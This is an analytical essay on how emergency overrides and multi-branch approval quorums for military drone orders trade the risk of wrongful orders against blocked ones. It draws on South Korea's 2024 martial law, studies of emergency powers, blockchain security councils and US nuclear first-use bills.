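Hospitals already let staff bypass a normal control in an emergency. A doctor outside a patient's care team usually can't open the patient's record. Break-glass access, named after the glass over a fire alarm, lets the doctor open it immediately and have the access reviewed afterward. Patients Know Best's *Access a patient record in an emergency (Break the glass access)* describes one version. The doctor selects the emergency option, sees a warning that the system will log the event, and can read the record until logging out. A registered patient gets an email, and the organisation's privacy officer gets a report of each emergency access.

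Engineers keep similar overrides for computer systems. *Auditing Break-Glass Access*, a guide from the software vendor hoop.dev, recommends recording who used the override, when, why and what they accessed, in a log that even administrators can't alter. It also recommends an instant alert and a review afterwards.

A break-glass rule has an effective threshold of one, because nobody else has to approve the access. It relies on the fear of being caught to deter misuse. This works fairly well for medical records because one wrongful look usually does limited harm, and the hospital can discipline the doctor afterward. It works best for fully reversible acts, such as pausing a coastal patrol.

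Reviewing an emergency override after the fact works poorly when the override may be used to remove the reviewers. If two officials use one to surround parliament, the log will record the coup in full, but they may arrest the auditor before the review takes place.

Reviews can also fail when nobody is trying to stop them. OAIC's *Handling of personal information* describes a survey of clinics and pharmacies by Australia's privacy regulator. The national health-record system's own data showed that all of them had used emergency access in 2022, but 65 percent of those that responded said they hadn't. Only 37 respondents, or one in six, gave the right number of uses.

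### From five approvals to two

If a declared crisis lowers the threshold from five of seven approvers to two, the system's safety depends on who can declare a crisis and what evidence they need. If any two approvers can declare one, the quorum is always a 2-of-7 rule.

The earlier probability model can include this. Let d be the chance that the crisis rule is in force at some point in the term when plotters could use it. The chance that a wrongful order is possible is then

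(1 − d) × P5 + d × P2,

where P5 is the chance that at least five approvers are corrupt and P2 is the chance that at least two are. With an independent 5 percent chance of corruption for each of the seven, P5 is 0.000006 and P2 is 0.044. If d is 0.1, the result is 0.0044, about 740 times the risk without a crisis rule. To avoid even doubling the original risk, d would have to be below about 1 in 7,400.

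Plotters can fake a crisis or wait for a real one. If a real crisis occurs in a fraction g of terms, and plotters could obtain a false declaration in a fraction f of the others, then d = g + (1 − g) × f. If both fractions are 5 percent, d is about 0.1, and a perfect test for false declarations would remove only about half of the added risk, because two corrupt approvers could still misuse the lower threshold during a real crisis, such as an invasion.

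The next table shows what a lower threshold achieves in a real crisis with one urgent order, assuming each approver is unavailable 30 percent of the time. The cost ratio is again the harm from a wrongful order divided by the harm from a blocked one.

| Approvals needed in the crisis (of 7) | Rightful order blocked | Wrongful order possible while the rule applies | Cost ratios for which this threshold is best |
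|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (no change) | 35% | 0.000006 | 1,200 to 54,000 |
| 4 | 13% | 0.0002 | 27 to 1,200 |
| 3 | 2.9% | 0.004 | 0.6 to 27 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.044 | 0.01 to 0.6 |

In normal times, with 10 percent of approvers unavailable, five approvals are best if a wrongful order would do between about 120 and 21,000 times as much harm as a blocked one. A government with a ratio of 500 should therefore drop to four approvals in a crisis, and one with a ratio of 5,000 should stay at five. An invasion also makes a blocked order more harmful, which reduces the ratio. But two approvals are best only if a blocked order would do more harm than a wrongful one. That might be true if defeat meant the end of the country, but it is a much stricter condition than being in an emergency.

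### South Korea, December 2024

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024. The *Constitution of the Republic of Korea* (1987; English text from KLRI) allows the president to do so in war, armed conflict or a similar emergency, but requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all members of the National Assembly requests it. The president could therefore start martial law alone, while the Assembly needed 151 of its 300 votes to end it.

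The constitution also requires the cabinet to discuss the declaration, and the prime minister and the ministers concerned to countersign it. In April 2025 the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office. According to The Korea Herald's *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, a translation of the verdict, the court found that Yoon had briefly explained his purpose to the prime minister and nine cabinet members, without letting the others state their opinions, and had gone ahead without the signatures. The troops moved anyway, but drones that checked for the signatures would not have, which is an advantage of enforcing such a rule in software.

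Software can't tell whether the signers have discussed anything, and courts have also found this hard to establish. Prosecutors argued that Yoon first called six cabinet members and added others only to reach a quorum. The Supreme Court confirmed his acquittal of perjury over his account of the meeting, according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026). A week earlier, it had overturned Prime Minister Han Duck-soo's conviction for aiding martial law. KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* reports that the judges ruled 9 to 3 that prosecutors hadn't proved Han called ministers to the meeting to help Yoon.

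Yoon cited the opposition's impeachments and budget cuts, and suspicions of election fraud, as grounds for martial law. The Constitutional Court later found that none of this amounted to a crisis that could justify it, but nobody had to verify that a crisis existed before the troops left their bases.

The Seoul High Court found on 4 December 2026 that Yoon had also approved sending drones into North Korea to provoke a response and create the conditions for martial law, as The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports. This is a problem for any rule that relies on sensors to confirm an emergency, because the sensors would have correctly detected a real attack if North Korea had fired back.

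The Assembly still had to gather 151 members. Police blockaded the building, and some members climbed over the wall. The Constitutional Court found that Yoon told the army's special warfare commander and others that the Assembly didn't seem to have its quorum yet, and that he ordered them to break down the doors and drag everyone out. The commander, Kwak Jong-keun, said he received the order but did not pass it on, according to OPB's *After trying to impose martial law, South Korea's president faces an impeachment* (2024).

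Others stalled. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused three times to let the troops' helicopters into Seoul's airspace because nobody would clearly explain their purpose, which delayed them by 40 minutes. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who had orders to remove legislators, told his soldiers to wait on the far side of a bridge. The Korea Times (2024) reported that soldiers sent to seize the election commission's servers went to a convenience store and ate instant noodles instead.

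At 01:02, two hours and 35 minutes after the declaration, the Assembly voted to end martial law. The motion received 190 votes, according to Asia Business Daily's *National Assembly Approves 'Martial Law Lift Proposal'*, and would have failed if the troops had kept 40 of those members out. The main opposition party alone held 170 seats, so the motion didn't need votes from Yoon's party. A president whose party controlled the Assembly might never have faced such a vote.

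The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to the passive way soldiers and police carried out their orders. Autonomous drones would probably have reached the Assembly before most of its members. The case therefore shows that a vote to stop can work, but not that it would have worked against a force that carried out its orders promptly.

A district court sentenced Yoon to life in prison in February 2026 for leading an insurrection. The appeal court is due to rule on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).

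### How often governments abuse emergency powers

Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, studied 853 declarations of emergency and classed 115 of them, or 13 percent, as unlawful. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to break their constitutions. Declarations made after political turmoil were more likely to be unlawful than those made after natural disasters.

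*Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that, by contrast, unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies during the pandemic. More permissive emergency provisions were associated with a higher risk of unlawful behaviour. Similarly, the 2022 study had found that emergencies with domestic causes were more often unlawful where the constitution allowed an emergency on more grounds.

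The 13 percent figure measures how often declarations are unlawful, not how often they are false. A government can break the rules during a real flood, and a weak constitution may permit a sham emergency. Still, if a country declared an emergency only once in ten terms and 13 percent of its declarations were unlawful, it would have an unlawful one about once every 75 terms, roughly a hundred times as often as the 1-in-7,400 limit above allows.

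Governments also prolong emergencies. Despite controls on emergency powers, US presidents now routinely renew emergencies with little restraint from Congress, according to Temple University's *Permanent Emergency*. An expiry date does little if the person who benefits from the emergency can extend it alone.

### Councils that need more signatures in a hurry

Some blockchains have security councils, elected groups that can change the software quickly if someone finds a dangerous flaw. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum, has a council of twelve. According to a proposal on the voting site Tally, the council could change the software at once with nine signatures, or with seven after delays totalling 13 days. Urgent changes therefore required more signatures, the opposite of an emergency rule that lowers the threshold.

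The reasoning is that a delay protects users, who can examine a change and withdraw their money before it takes effect. An instant change removes that protection, so it needs more signatures. According to an audit by ChainSecurity, Arbitrum's developers later wrote a change to require nine signatures for the slower route as well.

Arbitrum's rule works when members can be reached by phone, but it would work less well in a war. A government that copied it would have the most trouble acting when action was most urgent. If each of twelve members were unavailable 30 percent of the time, a nine-signature rule would fail 51 percent of the time and a seven-signature rule 12 percent.

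ENS, a naming service for Ethereum, instead limits what its security council can do. Four of the council's eight members can cancel a malicious proposal, according to ENS DAO, but they can't use the council to pass one. The council's mandate lasts two years. *[EP 6.50] [Social] Election of the New ENS DAO Security Council*, katherine.eth proposes a successor that would need five signatures and whose members could be removed for exceeding their mandate.

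### Having someone else declare the crisis

The Roman Republic separated the people who started an emergency from the person who gained power from it. As Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, describes it, the Senate could ask the two consuls, Rome's chief executives, to appoint a dictator, but a consul could not appoint himself. Consuls therefore had a reason to resist unless the danger was real. A dictator served for at most six months, depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. Rome appointed about ninety dictators over three centuries, and none of them overstayed. (Sulla and Caesar, who later took the title without a six-month limit, are outside that count.)

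A command quorum could similarly require two of three outsiders to declare the crisis. The table compares this with letting any two approvers declare it. It assumes that each outsider and approver has a 5 percent chance of being corrupt and a 30 percent chance of being unavailable in a crisis, and that a real crisis occurs in one term out of twenty.

| Who declares | Approvals then needed (of 7) | Wrongful order possible | Rightful order blocked in a crisis |
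|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no emergency rule) | 5 | 0.000006 | 35% |
| Any two approvers | 2 | 0.044 | 0.4% |
| Any two approvers | 4 | 0.0002 | 13% |
| Two of three outsiders | 2 | 0.0025 | 8% |
| Two of three outsiders | 4 | 0.00002 | 18% |

Having outsiders declare emergencies cuts the risk of a wrongful order by a factor of about 18 when two approvals are enough. Most of the remaining risk comes from real crises, which the outsiders would be right to declare. The model also assumes that honest outsiders can't be fooled, but a provoked attack of the kind Yoon allegedly sought might fool all three at once.

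### Making an emergency harder to prolong

Ackerman thinks the Roman model is impractical today, because a country shouldn't replace an experienced leader just as a crisis begins. His alternative, which he calls a supermajoritarian escalator, makes extensions harder to obtain as the emergency continues. The executive can act alone for one week, or two if the legislature isn't in session. A simple majority can then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months require 60 percent of the votes, the two after that require 70 percent, and every later extension requires 80 percent.

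The rising threshold gives a smaller and smaller minority a veto. Ackerman expects this to make leaders behave more moderately from the start, because they know they will soon need their opponents' votes. The rising threshold also lets legislators support an emergency right after an attack, when opposing it would be unpopular, and vote against it later. The threshold for a new emergency would fall gradually, on the same schedule, to prevent a government from letting one emergency lapse and immediately declaring another.

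The opposition also needs information to vote sensibly. Ackerman would give it a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, and those committees would have immediate access to all documents. The majority party would choose each chair from three opposition candidates. After the emergency, a committee with an opposition majority would publish a report within a year.

Ackerman's proposal responds to terrorism and mainly addresses detention that lasts for months. A coup by drone could be over within the first week, when the executive still acts alone, so a command quorum would need a much faster version. For example, two approvals might authorize drone use for an hour, four might extend it to six hours, and longer use might require five. This would limit a false alarm to an hour, but in a long war the number of approvals required would rise as approvers died. Ackerman allows for special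 arrangements if an attack prevents the legislature from meeting, and a quorum would need them too.

The default when no vote takes place may matter more than the exact percentages. Under South Korea's constitution, martial law continues until a majority of the Assembly votes to end it, so Yoon had a reason to keep legislators out. But under Article 76, certain emergency orders lose effect if the Assembly doesn't approve them. If martial law had worked the same way, with a short deadline, a blockade of the Assembly would have ended it. A crisis order to the drones should therefore lapse unless a full quorum confirms it, so that plotters who jam the other approvers lose their own authority. The drawback, as with a lease, is that an invader can also end a rightful order by jamming the approvers.

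Limits on the emergency power reduce the harm from a false declaration. Suppose a coup would do 200 times as much harm as a blocked order, but plotters whose drones were confined to the open sea could do at most twice as much harm as a blocked order. In the crisis described above, the best threshold would be four approvals for unrestricted orders and three for orders confined to the open sea.

### Having no override

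A government could also refuse to lower the threshold at all. Ackerman objects to such strictness in general because he thinks leaders won't accept paralysis after an attack and will ignore the rules, to public applause. Most constitution-writers seem to agree that some emergency provision is necessary. Horváth, in *Emergency Regimes in the European Constitutions*, found only two of forty constitutions with nothing on emergency powers.

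Officials could bypass a command quorum by lending their signing devices to a trusted aide before travelling, or by having an engineer install an update that skips the check. Either would be worse than a written emergency rule, because outsiders wouldn't know the effective threshold and nobody would have agreed on limits. Consistent with this argument, Bjørnskov and colleagues found that emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them. Governments may have skipped a step they found too slow, or the additional requirement may simply have given them one more rule to break.

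An informal bypass is riskier for plotters than a legal override, because they need technicians to carry it out and everyone who helps can see that it is illegal. Won reports that one South Korean army corps stayed in its barracks after its legal director advised that the declaration was unconstitutional, while other corps sent troops. Her advice would have been harder to give if a valid emergency rule had covered the order. The association between permissive provisions and unlawful emergencies also suggests that writing an override into law doesn't reliably keep governments within its limits, though a correlation can't prove this.

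A government can often get the benefit of an emergency rule by appointing more approvers instead. With 30 percent of approvers unavailable, a permanent 5-of-9 rule blocks 10 percent of rightful orders and leaves a 0.00003 probability that a wrongful one could be approved. Both figures are better than those for a 5-of-7 rule that any two approvers can lower to 4-of-7. The advantage depends on the two extra approvers being where an attack on the other seven won't reach them.

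## Quorums drawn from separate branches of government

Adding approvers does little good if the leader they are meant to check also controls the new ones. Drawing approvers from separate branches of government is one way to avoid this, though it lets each branch block any order.

Suppose the drones take orders from a group of nine people: three ministers, three legislators and three judges. One rule lets any three of them approve an order. Another requires approval from at least one person in each branch, so it also needs only three people.

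Each of the nine members is corrupt with probability 0.05, independently of the others. Under the any-three rule, corrupt members can pass a wrongful order if there are at least three of them, which has probability 0.0084. The branch rule also requires at least one of them to be in each branch. Each branch has a corrupt member with probability 1 − 0.95³, or 0.1426, so all three do with probability 0.1426³, or 0.0029. The risk is about a third as high because only 27 of the 84 possible trios have one member from each branch.

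The gap is much wider if the three ministers all obey one leader who wants the order, because the any-three rule then gives no protection. Under the branch rule, the order still needs a corrupt legislator and a corrupt judge, and the chance of having both is 0.1426², or about 0.020.

The table adds two more rules and the cost in blocked orders, with each person unavailable 10 percent of the time.

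| Rule for nine people | Wrongful, independent faults | Wrongful, executive captured | Wrongful, executive and legislature captured | Blocked, independent absences | Blocked, one branch lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any three | 0.0084 | 1 | 1 | 0.000003 | 0.0013 |
| One from each branch | 0.0029 | 0.020 | 0.14 | 0.0030 | 1 |
| Any five | 0.00003 | 0.033 | 1 | 0.0009 | 0.11 |
| Two from each branch | 0.0000004 | 0.00005 | 0.007 | 0.082 | 1 |

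Under the branch rule, no order can be approved after a bomb at the supreme court, or while all three judges refuse everything because of a quarrel over their pay. In either case, under the any-three rule, the other six members fail to produce three approvals only 0.13 percent of the time.

A plain 5-of-9 rule handles ordinary corruption and absence better than a rule requiring one approval from each branch, and it is only slightly worse when a leader has captured the executive. If that is the only kind of capture, the branch rule permits fewer wrongful orders only when the probability of capture exceeds about 19 percent. The branch rule is clearly better when one party holds two branches, because six obedient members can meet the 5-of-9 threshold by themselves.

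Requiring one approval per branch also doesn't prevent contradictory orders, because three separate trios could each sign one without anyone signing twice. If the rule requires two approvals from each branch, any two quorums share at least one minister, one legislator and one judge, so contradictory orders require a corrupt member in all three branches. But this rule blocks 8 percent of rightful orders even in normal conditions.

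### Certifying a nuclear launch

No government is publicly known to require a quorum drawn from separate branches for military orders. The closest proposals concern American nuclear weapons, which the president can launch alone.

Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, proposed that two officials besides the president certify a first strike. The defence secretary would confirm that the order came from the president, and the attorney general that it was legal. Either could name a designee. The requirement would not apply under enemy attack.

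Certification was meant partly to protect the president's authority. Officers who receive a strange order might carry it out without question, or they might disobey a valid one. Certification would give them legal grounds to refuse an uncertified order and more reason to trust a certified one. It would also make it harder for a hacker or a rogue aide to insert a false order.

Both certifiers belong to the executive, however, and the president can dismiss them. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than do it, but the next official in line carried out the order that evening. In *All the King's Weapons*, a Federation of American Scientists report, Knight-Boyle (2025) likewise doubts that a defence secretary would restrain the president who appointed them.

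An article from the Arms Control Association describes a cross-branch proposal requiring the president, the vice-president and the Speaker of the House to agree to a strike. The president can't dismiss either of the other two, but the rule is 3-of-3, so any one of them could block a strike. The article rejects a role for the Supreme Court as ludicrous.

Betts and Waxman's plan has not become law, and no administration has publicly adopted it. They preferred that the executive adopt the procedure itself, with legislation as the alternative.

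### The bills on first use

In 1972, Senator William Fulbright tried to bar the president from using nuclear weapons first without approval from Congress. Senator Ed Markey's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* has the same purpose. It would forbid spending federal money on a first strike unless Congress has declared war and expressly authorized the strike in the declaration.

The bill treats a strike as retaliation only if the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that a nuclear strike on the United States or an ally has occurred. In the 2017 version, the president alone made that finding, so the president could have avoided the rule by declaring that an attack had happened. The new wording prevents this but gives two appointees a way to hold up real retaliation.

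*The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*, from Representative Scott Peters, would require less. Within the seven days before a first strike, the defence secretary would have to certify to five congressional leaders that the president's decision was valid and legal. The leaders would have no vote, so only the president and the defence secretary, both in the executive branch, would have to agree. The requirement would not apply in a declared war, after a nuclear attack, or once early-warning systems had detected a missile heading for the United States or an ally. A false alarm like those of 1979 and 1980 might seem to meet the last condition.

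Peters first filed the measure as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and its supporters include a former defence secretary and a former head of the National Security Agency (Office of Rep. Scott Peters, *Rep. Peters Introduces Bill to Limit the President's Authority*, 2025). The Iran war brought new support. Rep. Gabe Vasquez endorsed the bill in April (Office of Rep. Gabe Vasquez, *Rep. Vasquez Backs Bill to Prevent President from Unilaterally Escalating Iran War*, 2026), and in October more than 200 groups asked Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran (Common Dreams, *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran*, 2026).

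Neither measure has advanced. The bill tracker PolicySoup lists Peters' bill and the House version of Markey's as still in committee (*H.R. 3564 (119th) Passage Likelihood*; *H.R. 669 (119th) Policy Lenses*). Both will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Anderson (2026) points out in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* that they will lack the votes to overcome a Senate filibuster on their own or to override a veto. A new first-use bill would face the same obstacles.

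### Warrants and multi-member nuclear bodies

America's Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 is a working example of approval by two branches. Under the act, the government normally needs an order from a special court to wiretap a suspected foreign agent inside the country. The attorney general approves the application, and a judge then decides whether there is probable cause.

In an emergency, the attorney general can authorize the wiretap before a judge approves it, but must tell a judge at the time and apply for an order within seven days. If the judge refuses, the surveillance must stop and the government generally can't use what it collected.

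Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 has a similar "double lock", in which a minister issues a warrant and a judicial commissioner must approve it before it takes effect. An urgent warrant can take effect at once but ends if the commissioner does not approve it within three working days. Intercepting the communications of a member of parliament also requires the prime minister's approval. In 2024 Parliament let the prime minister designate other senior ministers to give that approval in urgent cases when the prime minister is incapacitated or has no secure link. This provides alternates for a required approver but keeps the approval within the executive branch.

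Both systems remain in force. Critics call the American court a rubber stamp because it rejected only about a dozen of more than 30,000 applications in its first three decades or so. That count excludes applications that officials improved or never submitted. The court's presiding judge told senators in 2013 that about a quarter of applications over three months had changed substantially during review.

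Surveillance is only partly comparable to weapons, because a court can order officials to stop listening and discard the recordings but can't undo a strike. Courts also receive most surveillance requests one at a time and with some notice, which may not be possible during an invasion.

India and Pakistan have nuclear command bodies with several members. India's Political Council, which the prime minister chairs, is the only body that can authorize a nuclear strike. A second council, led by the national security adviser, advises it and carries out its orders. Pakistan's National Command Authority, also under the prime minister, combines senior ministers with military chiefs. In November 2025 a constitutional amendment abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs and created a commander of strategic forces, whom the prime minister appoints on the army chief's recommendation. The amendment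 probably concentrates influence in the army.

Neither country has published a voting rule that settles whether one member can block a launch. The ministers on both bodies normally sit in parliament, but neither body reserves seats for the opposition or the courts.

### The commander-in-chief objection

*Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons* (Mulligan, 2017), a Congressional Research Service memo, sets out both sides of the debate over such limits. Opponents argue that the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief includes the choice of weapons. One legal scholar compared a law against using a particular weapon to a law telling the president to move a unit from one hill to another. The objection is strongest when the country is under attack, since the Supreme Court held during the Civil War that the president must meet force with force without waiting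 for Congress.

Supporters reply that the constitution lets Congress declare war, raise armies and make rules for them. If it can refuse to build a weapon, they argue, it can limit how the president uses one. A president who defies a statute is also in the weakest legal position and must show that the power belongs to the president alone. Mulligan found no case in which a court struck down an act of Congress for invading an exclusive presidential power over military operations. But courts usually dismiss such disputes without deciding them, so the absence of such a ruling does not prove that a first-use law would survive.

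The 2017 bill forbade the president to carry out a first strike, while both 2025 bills forbid spending money on one. Congress has often used its control of spending to end or limit military operations, so the newer wording may be easier to defend. The Office of Rep. Scott Peters also argues that the Constitution doesn't define the commander-in-chief's powers, which leaves Congress room to act. Betts and Waxman would have the attorney general judge each order's legality, which avoids part of the dispute because Congress need not define in advance when a president may strike alone.

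A mixed quorum has a further problem in the United States, because its legislators would be executing military decisions as well as making law. In 1991 the Supreme Court struck down a board of nine members of Congress that could veto decisions about Washington's airports. It would probably also strike down a board that could veto drone orders. Congress could instead pass a statute requiring its own authorization, as Markey's bill would, but authorization would then require votes in both chambers rather than one legislator's signature. A country with a different constitution could put opposition legislators on the quorum.

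### Secrecy, speed and blame

More approvers mean more people who could leak a plan. Forethought suggests that software could flag suspicious government use of AI to bodies that already handle secrets, such as the surveillance court or congressional committees. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* proposes a full legal and policy review of every pre-planned nuclear option in advance, so that fewer people have to learn about a particular operation on the day. Such a review can't cover operations that nobody has anticipated.

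Betts and Waxman answer the objection about speed with an exemption for enemy attacks. Knight-Boyle replies that officials could lose time arguing over whether the exemption applies. A former defence official interviewed for that report worried more about a president who becomes erratic during a war, when an exemption is most likely to apply, than about one who suddenly goes mad. Peters' bill reduces this problem by exempting only wars declared by Congress, which has declared none since the Second World War. Whitlark (2019) urges caution before Congress legislates any oversight of launch authority.

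Shared approval can also blur responsibility. If a strike goes wrong, the president can blame the attorney general's legal advice, and the attorney general can blame the president's decision. Under the certification plan, each official answers a separate question, so an inquiry could establish who got what wrong. Ministers in a drone quorum could likewise sign that an order is necessary and judges that it is lawful, so that the judges would share no blame for a lawful but foolish attack.

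Knight-Boyle also finds it undemocratic for unelected officials to hold, in effect, a veto over the president. Using the vice-president and the Speaker, as proposed, answers that objection, since voters elect both in some form. The objection is harder to answer for judges, whose independence depends partly on not facing the same voters as the president.

### One party in every branch

Drawing a quorum from separate branches doesn't help much if one party controls all of them. If plotters control the executive and legislature, there is still an 86 percent chance that they find no corrupt judge to complete a one-per-branch quorum. Once they also control a judge, the rule offers no protection. Forethought describes a scenario in which a popular president replaces officials with loyal AI systems and the judiciary permits it under pressure. Those judges need not belong to the president's party.

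A government shouldn't rely on election results to keep oversight divided, even though party control often changes. Forethought expected a Congress controlled by the other party to have more reason to supervise the president's use of AI, and Congress will have that incentive from January 2027. A more dependable safeguard would be to reserve one of the legislature's three seats for the opposition and require that member's approval for any order to send drones inland. This would stop a party that held all the other seats, but it would also let one opposition politician block a lawful deployment against an armed uprising. Peters' bill gives the opposition information without a veto, because the minority leaders of both chambers are among those who receive the certificate.

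### When the court is silent

A court can take part by holding either a power to approve, so that no order runs without its consent, or a power to veto, so that an order runs unless the court objects. The two powers have the same effect if the court always answers in time. If the court is silent, the order is blocked under a power to approve but runs under a power to veto.

The table covers the case where the other approvers have already signed. The court is corrupt with probability 0.05, and any answer a corrupt court gives is wrong.

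| Chance the court is silent | Wrongful order runs: approval required | Wrongful order runs: veto only | Rightful order blocked: approval required | Rightful order blocked: veto only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.045 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.045 |
| 50% | 0.025 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.025 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Requiring the court's approval, instead of giving it a veto, makes wrongful orders less likely to be carried out and legitimate orders more likely to be blocked. Each probability changes by the chance that the court doesn't respond. The better choice therefore depends on how many of the orders that reach the court are wrongful and how much harm each kind of error does. If 1 in 100 is wrongful, requiring approval is better only when carrying out a wrongful order does more than 99 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one. A government might reasonably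 give the court a veto over coastal patrols and require its approval to send drones into the capital.

A court's silence may not be equally likely for legitimate and illegitimate orders, because an enemy or a plotter can cause it deliberately. If the court has to approve orders, an invader would jam its communications to block a defensive order. If the court can only veto, plotters would jam its communications so that their order takes effect by default, or submit the order at 3 a.m. with a ten-minute deadline.

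Judges may also decline to rule. American courts have dismissed war-powers cases because they considered the question political, thought the case premature or found that the plaintiff lacked standing. Under a veto rule, each dismissal would let the order proceed. A quorum law would have to require the court to approve or reject the order, as a judge must with a warrant application.

Congress's attempt to end the Iran war shows how weak a veto can be without enforcement. In June 2026, both chambers directed a president to withdraw forces for the first time since the War Powers Resolution of 1973 (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*). The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) had already called the measure an unconstitutional legislative veto without the force of law, citing the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha*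 (1983). The advocacy group Demand Progress replies that *Chadha* concerned one chamber overturning an immigration decision made under power Congress had delegated, whereas this measure concerned ending hostilities Congress never authorized. Finucane and Bridgeman (2026), in *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, describe the president as having defied Congress, and the war was still going on in late November.

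The president could veto an ordinary law to end the war, and 34 of the 100 senators could then block an override. If the war had needed approval in advance, a majority in either chamber could have prevented it by doing nothing. Drones could be built to obey a stop signal from Congress, so that a vote to end the war would take effect at once. But Mulligan reports a common view that Congress may not give orders directly to the president's subordinates, and a signal to the drones would closely resemble such an order.

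Emergency warrants offer a compromise because they let an action begin without a court's approval but require approval for it to continue. Ministers and legislators could send the drones south immediately, and the order would lapse after 12 hours unless a judge approved it. But 12 hours is long enough for a coup, so an order to send drones inland would still need a judge's approval first.
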